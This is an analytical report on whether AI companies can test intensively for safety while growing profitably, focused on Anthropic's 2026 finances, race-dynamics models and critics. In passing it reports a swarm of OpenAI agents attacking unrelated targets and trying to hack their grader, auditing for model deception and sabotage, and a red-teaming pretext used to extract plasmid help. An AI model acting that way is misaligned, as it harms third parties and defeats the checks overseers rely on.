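# Can AI companies test heavily for safety and still make money, and will their rivals follow?

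## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and they compete with several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. These companies do safety testing before and after releasing a model, checking it for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as restricted access or a filter on dangerous requests. Testing takes staff, computing power and time, and a rival that skips it can release sooner. This could lead to a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes every company to cut its safety work.

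Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that this pressure is real. But he argues that a company can test its models intensively, publish what it finds, grow fast and make a profit, and that doing so can lead other large developers to follow.

The definition of a "large" developer is partly a matter of convention. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on AI safety, set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic passed that threshold only in 2025. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

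### Why Anthropic is the main test

Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He and the colleagues with whom he founded Anthropic in 2021 had come to believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that fairly simple AI systems get better at nearly every mental task when developers train them with more data and computing power. If they were right, the technology would matter for whole economies and for national security, and its makers would have to build it with great care. The group felt that OpenAI's leadership was not taking this seriously. This is one side's account, from Amodei's March 2025 appearance at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. The transcript is titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

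Anthropic also has an unusual legal form, as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists what the company must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore have little power to make Anthropic cut testing to increase profit. But the duty to balance interests sets no minimum amount of testing, and the founders' control protects testing only as long as they want it to.

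Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the enterprise share at 80% in the middle of the year. Citing the company's amended filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. A bank or software firm may have reasons to pay for a well-tested model that someone choosing a free chatbot doesn't, so a good result for Anthropic may not carry over to a developer that relies on advertising or consumer subscriptions.

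### Amodei's statements of the claim

At the CFR event, Michael Froman, the council's president, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission all marketing, and asked for specific examples. Amodei gave four. Anthropic had paid for research into how AI models work internally during years when the work had no commercial value, and had published the results. It had developed a way of training models on a written set of principles. It had held back the first version of Claude, its model, for roughly six months shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a delay he thought had "real commercial consequences". It had also been the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and he said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

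In two of these examples Anthropic accepted a cost, and in one rivals followed. In none of them did safety work bring in money. Amodei also described the years since the split from OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody can separate the effects of the companies' different levels of caution from those of their different products, customers and funding.

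Amodei (2026) stated the claim most plainly in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had set out to prove that a developer can "build carefully and succeed commercially". The company also hoped that its rivals would start competing with it over safety. He calls the result a race to the top.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the idea on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wrote that the race to the top starts with one company "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". Other companies then adopt the practices, partly because of what he calls "market-like forces": they can use the published research, they compete for the same staff, and they face a better-informed public. He wrote that "at many points" Anthropic had given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead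 for the sake of its mission, though he gave no figure for the revenue in that passage. He also conceded that a leading company can influence the others more, but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. The argument therefore depends partly on commercial success, because Anthropic's example would lose much of its influence if caution made the company fall far behind.

By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was no longer relying only on Anthropic's example to influence its rivals. In the September essay he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match one of Anthropic's new commitments, and in the November essay he outlined federal legislation. This is in slight tension with his view that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", although he could consistently believe that example works for some practices and that others need a law.

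Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race, and he looks to regulation to change what the market rewards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that companies copy each other's practices when job candidates ask for them, but objects to the standard they would be copying. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate", and thinks reaching it isn't worthwhile if that also means racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He also judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

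### Safety testing and what companies publish

Intensive safety testing includes dangerous-ability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The standard example is whether a model's instructions alone would let an unskilled person do something that today takes a doctorate in virology. Testers ask the model expert questions, or compare how far people get on a task with and without its help. Similar tests cover cyberattacks and the ability to carry out AI research.

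In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. Amodei gave the CFR audience the example of a user who claims to be taking a virology class at Stanford and asks for help making a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The model has to detect false claims like this while still helping real students, because a safeguard that turns away honest customers costs the company money. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic could block this narrow range of dangerous tasks without harming a model's commercial viability. This forecast is one of the easiest parts of the claim to check.

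Behavioural assessment examines what a model does when nobody is asking it for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives its users, cheats on a task or goes beyond its instructions. Amodei describes an example of what testers look for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions on a computer) attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

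Companies run most of these tests themselves. Outside testers include government institutes, which examine models for national security risks, and independent groups such as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They usually get a finished model and limited time to test it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can examine how the company trains its models as well as the models themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and according to Amodei it had begun working with them by November.

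Even very thorough testing leaves gaps. Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary software will never do a certain thing, but they cannot prove this for a model. Amodei told the CFR audience that nobody knows what a model can do until a million people are using it, which is why monitoring continues after release. Evidence that a company can afford heavy testing is therefore not evidence that its products are safe.

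Developers publish three main kinds of document about this work. A safety framework is a written policy on which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what protections each one requires. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Amodei described it in 2025 as a series of levels with stricter protections at each step, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required protections are not ready. A framework's thresholds can also matter to investors. In November 2026 Anthropic warned them that it might "imminently" meet the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo found the warning among the risk factors in the amended filing.

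A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the overall risk from all of a developer's models. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but length is a poor measure of candour. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession about these documents in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company can test extensively and publish little, or publish at length about weak tests.

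### Revenue, profit and loss

Whether a company "makes money" depends on which line of its accounts one reads. Suppose a small developer sells $100 million of access to its model between July and September, $40 million of it in September. Running the business costs $105 million. Of that, $85 million goes on computing, salaries and rent, $15 million is pay in the form of shares, and $5 million is a charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity. The developer has also borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Its shares have become more valuable, so the notes have too, and it must record a loss of $60 million although no cash has left the bank. Leaving interest and tax aside, the quarter looks like this:

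| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales from July to September | $100 million |
| Run-rate revenue | September's $40 million × 12 | $480 million a year |
| Operating profit or loss | $100 million − $105 million | $5 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | ($100 million − $85 million) ÷ $100 million | 15% |
| Net profit or loss | −$5 million − $60 million | $65 million loss |

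Run-rate revenue, which Fortune (2026) describes as a projection of full-year revenue from a shorter period, is a forecast, not money received. It makes a company with rising sales look better, and it assumes that September's customers will stay. Adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding items the company chooses, here share-based pay and the charity charge. Paying staff in shares is still a cost to the existing owners, though companies defend excluding such items by saying they use no cash. Net loss includes everything, even changes in the value of notes, and those changes have almost no bearing on whether customers pay more than the service costs.

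The gaps between these measures can be enormous. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, an adjusted operating margin of 15% and a net loss of $23.3 billion for July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A supporter and a critic could each quote a correct number from that quarter and reach opposite conclusions. Operating profit is the fairest single measure of whether careful development covers its costs, but it does not isolate the cost of caution, because a company's accounts combine testers' salaries and computing with other expenses and do not record sales lost by releasing late.

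### Four questions

Amodei's claim combines several propositions, and some could be true while others are false. It divides into four questions.

1. Can a company that tests heavily be profitable and grow? One clear case is enough for a yes. It would not tell us how many companies could manage the same, or for how long.

2. Does the testing help the business, cost it money or make no difference? Growth alone cannot settle this. Anthropic may have grown because customers trust its testing, or because its models are good at writing software and customers put up with the rest. The ideal comparison would be with an Anthropic that tested less, and no such company exists. What remains is indirect evidence, such as customers' stated reasons, contracts lost and the length of delays. In the November essay Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest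 stage of training, by at least six weeks. The main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

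3. Do rivals copy it? Here the order of events is a weak guide. A company that adopts a safety framework a few months after Anthropic may be imitating it, answering pressure from a government, or finishing something it had already begun. Influence also runs both ways. Amodei told the CFR audience that other companies sometimes "do something great and we follow them".

4. Do rivals copy the expensive parts as well as the cheap ones? A written policy costs some staff time. Delaying a model, turning away paying customers or giving outsiders the run of the building costs far more, and an industry could adopt every document Anthropic has invented without taking on any of that. Anthropic itself will not bear every cost alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will take in embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow the pace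 of development only if the whole industry does. A promise of that second sort is a competitor-contingent commitment. Since then Anthropic has taken a modest step by itself. It will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research to improve later ones, an experiment that, as Lotz reports, Amodei regards as a small beginning.

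## How one developer's safety work could spread to rivals, and why it might not

Amodei names five channels through which a safety practice could spread from Anthropic to other developers: job candidates, customers, the media, published methods and better-informed public oversight. He describes seeing this happen only with job candidates. Most formal models of AI races instead predict a race to the bottom. Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends heavily on how much time a safety measure takes.

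### The five channels

Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei writes that many joined because of its reputation for one responsible practice or another. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this.

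This is plausible. Few people can train frontier models, and a developer that loses several of them over one policy may win the next by copying it. But Amodei doesn't name a practice, a company or a date, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. He also hears mainly from people who took his offer. Candidates who chose a rival because it releases faster or pays better create the opposite pressure, and he has less reason to hear about them. Competition for staff is also more likely to spread practices that candidates can see from outside, such as a published policy, than thorough testing.

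Amodei says only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic with customers and the media, and he gives no example. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gives reasons to expect weak pressure from customers. It points out that customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, any more than airline passengers can judge aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure may be catastrophic or irreversible. Many of the people harmed may also not be customers.

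Customer pressure should therefore work best on faults that users run into, such as invented answers or an agent that deletes the wrong files, and worst on rare, large harms, such as help with a biological weapon. Reporters can tell customers about failures after they happen, but reporters depend largely on what developers choose to publish for test results.

Published methods are the easiest thing to copy, because a rival gets the research without paying for it. Amodei says only that other companies "could" adopt Anthropic's technical innovations, but there is a precedent. In 2017 he co-wrote a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. The method spread across the industry. But it also made chatbots far more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it, and Amodei's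 critics count it among the things that started the race. A safety method that improves the product will spread anyway, but rivals have less reason to adopt one that makes the product slower, more expensive or less capable.

Public oversight could spread safety work even to rivals that don't want to copy it. If detailed risk analyses help legislators write better rules, those rules also bind companies that don't care about their reputation. Amodei argues that publishing such analyses improves oversight, but in his account of the race to the top he doesn't cite a rule that came about this way.

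He compares all these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand. They happen implicitly and in many places at once, so people underestimate them, though he considers them "very strong". But outsiders can hardly check such effects, except by looking at what rivals went on to do.

### A model of the race to the bottom

The best-known formal case for pessimism is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

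A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

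- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The two are equal when s = μ/(e × n), with s capped at 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

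The authors then changed what the teams know. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capability usually increases the danger because a team can see how close the others are. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

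This is a problem for a strategy that relies on publishing test results, since a system card shows rivals how capable a developer's AI is. But the information in Armstrong and colleagues' model covers capability, not safeguards, and they concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model also gives some reason to want a lead, because only a team that is well ahead can be careful without falling behind. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so their leads may be too short to allow much care.

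The model's main limitation here is that it leaves out every channel Amodei names. The teams have no customers, their staff never leave and nobody publishes a safety method. A team can improve its position only by taking fewer precautions. The model therefore describes competition when nothing rewards caution, and the dispute is about whether anything rewards it in practice.

### Five conditions for cooperation

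Askell and colleagues had the same worry but asked what could change the outcome. They noticed that drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies lose money on unsafe products. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures.

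They treated the problem as a choice between cooperating, meaning developing responsibly, and defecting. A company weighs what it would get from each choice if its rival cooperates and if its rival defects, according to how likely it thinks each is. Five things make cooperation more attractive:

1. **High trust.** The company thinks its rival will probably cooperate too.
2. **Shared upside.** Both do well if both are careful.
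3. **Low exposure.** A company that is careful alone doesn't lose much.
4. **Low advantage.** A company that cuts corners while its rival is careful doesn't gain much.
5. **Shared downside.** Both do badly if both cut corners.

If recruits and customers favour the careful company, as in Amodei's argument, a company loses less by being careful alone (its exposure) and gains less by cutting corners alone (its advantage). Transparency about intentions can raise trust, but Askell and colleagues warned that trust and distrust both reinforce themselves, so if one company visibly loses confidence in the other, the other has reason to lose confidence too.

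Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry regulates itself, above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent programme. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice, and it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. That agreement may be one reason for the higher rating. If so, voluntary standards may work best where somebody outside the industry can enforce them.

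The paper is explicitly a study of pessimistic scenarios. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, though its authors acknowledged that companies entering a market later often do better. If that holds in AI, developers lose less by delaying a release, and the pressure to cut testing is weaker.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Two firms each earn 50. Full testing costs a firm c = 2. A firm that tests while its rival skips testing loses L in sales because it releases later, but gains V from customers and staff who prefer a careful company. The rival gains L and loses V. Each firm that skips testing also causes H = 3 of expected harm to both firms, for example through a disaster that brings lawsuits and emergency regulation on the whole industry.

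If the rival tests, a firm gets 50 − c by testing and 50 + L − V − H by skipping, so testing is better when V + H > L + c. If the rival skips, the firm gets 50 − c − L + V − H by testing and 50 − 2H by skipping, so testing is better under the same condition. When that condition holds, testing is the firm's best choice whatever the rival does.

With V = 2, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Short delay (L = 1) | Long delay (L = 10) |
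|---|---|---|
| Both test | 48 each | 48 each |
| One tests, one skips | Tester 46, skipper 46 | Tester 37, skipper 55 |
| Both skip | 44 each | 44 each |

With the short delay, V + H is 5 and L + c is 3, so each firm does better by testing, and both end up with 48. With the long delay, L + c is 12. A firm whose rival tests can then raise its payoff from 48 to 55 by skipping the tests, and a firm whose rival skips them would lower its payoff from 44 to 37 by testing. Both firms therefore skip the tests and end up with 44, less than the 48 each would get if both tested.

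Testing stops being worthwhile at L = 3. Customers and staff can change a firm's decision near that point. Without them (V = 0), a firm facing the short delay would be indifferent between testing and skipping. But to make testing worthwhile with the long delay, V would have to exceed 9, or the penalty for skipping would have to exceed 7. Safety measures that cause short delays can therefore spread by example, while those that cause long delays need something stronger, such as a rule that applies to both firms.

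The example ignores that testing comes in degrees and that firms differ in size and in how much risk they think there is. H includes only the harm to the two firms, not the much larger harm a disaster could do to everyone else. The firms also choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. V depends on what customers and staff can see, so a rival might earn the same goodwill with a well-written policy and little testing.

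### What newer models add

Economists returned to the subject in 2026, but they mostly studied the speed of AI development rather than testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, but the developer considers only its own share of the harm it risks.

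In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the absolute figures mean little and the comparisons are more useful.

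A single developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one developer alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. If it slows only slightly, they may slow a little, keep their pace or even speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving developer keeps.

In the other comparison, Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to about 54%, even though the developers respond by racing faster. More safety work can thus spread through an industry and reduce the risk without slowing the industry down. However, the payoff that Gan's developers maximise includes no revenue from customers, so the model excludes by assumption any commercial reward for being careful.

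*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, reaches a more hopeful result under some conditions. It models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, holding back is in each firm's own interest, even without government intervention. At risk levels in between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself.

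Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger. The results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more tempted to cut safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when they see a rival abandon restraint. Developers that release models every few months look more like these firms.

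Transparency can backfire, though. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. In the model, both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly. But somewhat faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

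Some evidence also comes from an experiment in which people raced in pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

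The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to Safe if their opponent had chosen Safe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

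This fits both theories, since players copied caution as well as risk-taking. But the evidence is modest. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. An individual playing for small stakes is also very different from a company with investors. And the setback hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm everyone.

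### Does competition reward safer models anyway?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the pressure to release new models has improved them. He says competition has given developers strong incentives to build better tools for finding and fixing bad behaviour. On this view, a model that deceives its users is a worse product, so no company needs to set an example out of principle.

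Rinehart's main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A second model then scores the result. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell substantially during 2025, at Google and OpenAI as well as at Anthropic. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, saying developers can "hill-climb on" such a score, meaning they can improve it step by step.

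The trend is evidence that several rivals improved at once, but it doesn't show why, because commercial pressure, published research and imitation of Anthropic would all produce the same decline. A score that developers try to improve may also become a less reliable guide to how models behave outside the test. Rinehart says the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability, and he singles out xAI as "a different story altogether". Five months after his article, Amodei wrote about the OpenAI agents that attacked unrelated targets.

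The xAI exception suggests that competition can make most developers safer without making every developer safe enough. When a fault annoys customers, the first company to fix it puts pressure on the others to follow, but nothing sets a minimum standard or a deadline. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, a long time in an industry where models change every few months.

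How much it matters if some rivals don't follow depends on the harm. For ordinary reliability, raising the average safety standard is a clear gain, and customers can avoid the worst product. For a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, the least careful company matters most, and it is also the least likely to care about its reputation for safety. This is a reason to add legal minimum standards to the race to the top, as Amodei now proposes, rather than abandon it.

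### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

A more hostile criticism is that Anthropic makes the underlying problem worse. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its safety branding to attract investors, staff and the public.

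The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral pause commitments and for lobbying to weaken safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

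The signatories hold very different views. Some want AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to accelerate it. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. Their agreement is a striking judgement on Anthropic's image, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic has sped up the field. People who want faster AI can sign for other reasons, and the statement doesn't estimate how fast AI would have developed without the company.

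Anthropic's entry added a competitor, and in most models of the AI race an extra competitor raises the danger. In Gan's scenario, going from two developers to three shortens the race from about 28 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. However, the developers in that scenario are identical, so the model cannot represent a newcomer that is more careful than the rest.

A strong leader may also make the companies behind it less careful. Players in the experiment took more risks when they were behind, and in the pattern of restraint described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up. Anthropic's reputation for safety could add to this effect by attracting skilled researchers and investment, which would help it build more capable models that its rivals would then have to match.

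Some critics begin with what Anthropic's founders did before the company started in 2021. At OpenAI, Amodei and several of the others led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, early large language models. In January 2020 they published research showing how predictably such models improve with size, which gave other developers a reason to build bigger ones. But most of the industry fully committed to large models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, two years after Amodei had left. Nobody can say with confidence how long that would have taken without the founders' earlier work.

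Amodei concedes that a leader speeds up the field, but he argues that a careful company can still make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, he says, so the useful question is how they build it. He says Anthropic has handled the tension between speeding up the field and lowering its risk imperfectly and has made "many mistakes". He also denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

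Amodei also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when a company isn't in the lead. That makes it harder for him to justify leading, which would only strengthen a pull on rivals that already exists, while speeding up the AI race for everybody. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Someone could accept everything he says about recruits and published research and still think that Anthropic should stay a few months behind.

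Anthropic's case against slowing down alone is easier to defend. In June 2026 the company said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*). The long-delay column of the invented example shows this situation. Many people inside the industry seem to share the view. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The argument's weakness is that any developer can make it, even one that would not slow down if the others did.

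At the end of November, Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases means giving up sales, so it is more credible than a promise. But it doesn't by itself stop a company from developing more capable models in private, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, private progress makes restraint hard to sustain. Rivals that cannot see what Anthropic is building may assume that it is still developing models at full speed.

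## What Anthropic's 2026 accounts show about profit and growth

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while it did the testing Amodei describes. The company made an operating profit from April to June 2026 but a loss in the following quarter. These results come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added July to September. Rijo notes that the interim accounts are unaudited.

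| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

The dollar figures for January to March are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

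Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to Nolan. At the slower rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, rose from roughly $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The adjusted margin fell because revenue grew faster.

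### Why the operating profit became a loss

Anthropic gives two main causes. It used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than computing it books for several years. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a $567 million loss. The effect of the short-term computing is harder to work out, because Anthropic needed the computing power anyway and could have avoided only the extra it paid for short-term deals. If a long contract had cost at least 11% less, the saving would have covered the loss. The description of the short-term price as "significantly more" suggests the gap was bigger than that.

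Neither cause is a cost of testing. Companies rent computing at short notice when they need more than they have booked, which happens mostly when they are growing fast. Some of the $5.0 billion may have paid for safety research or tests, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't break it down by purpose.

Nolan also reports that lower prices on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, and she suggests that rivals' price cuts may be the reason. A developer that has to match its rivals' prices has less money left for work that customers don't see.

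Anthropic told investors that it expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue. It has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which run over the next two decades according to Rijo. The total is about 13 times what the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. About $121 billion of the commitments is for the cloud business of Google, one of its main rivals. Anthropic says new long-term capacity will let it replace expensive short-term capacity, so margins may recover.

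These commitments could make caution more expensive in future, because a company with fixed computing bills has to pay them even while it delays a model, instead of saving some of the cost by using less. For now, though, Anthropic is under little financial pressure to hurry. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

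### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, for a total net loss of about $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion. A reader who saw only these figures might think the business was collapsing.

Most of the first-half net loss came from a $72.4 billion charge on Anthropic's convertible notes, which became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $693 million, and the remaining $7.6 billion or so came from other items outside the operating result. The notes also caused most of the third-quarter net loss.

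So Anthropic's reported loss grew as its prospects looked better. The charge does reflect a real effect on existing owners, who own a smaller share of the company when noteholders become shareholders. But Mowshowitz regards the notes as already converted in practice, and if he is right, charges this large should not continue for long.

### How much Anthropic spends on safety

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. He didn't say how large the fraction was, or whether he meant money, staff or computing, and the company's headline results don't list it separately.

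In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that they come from the teams that build its models. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the two moves together probably involve a little over 2% of its staff.

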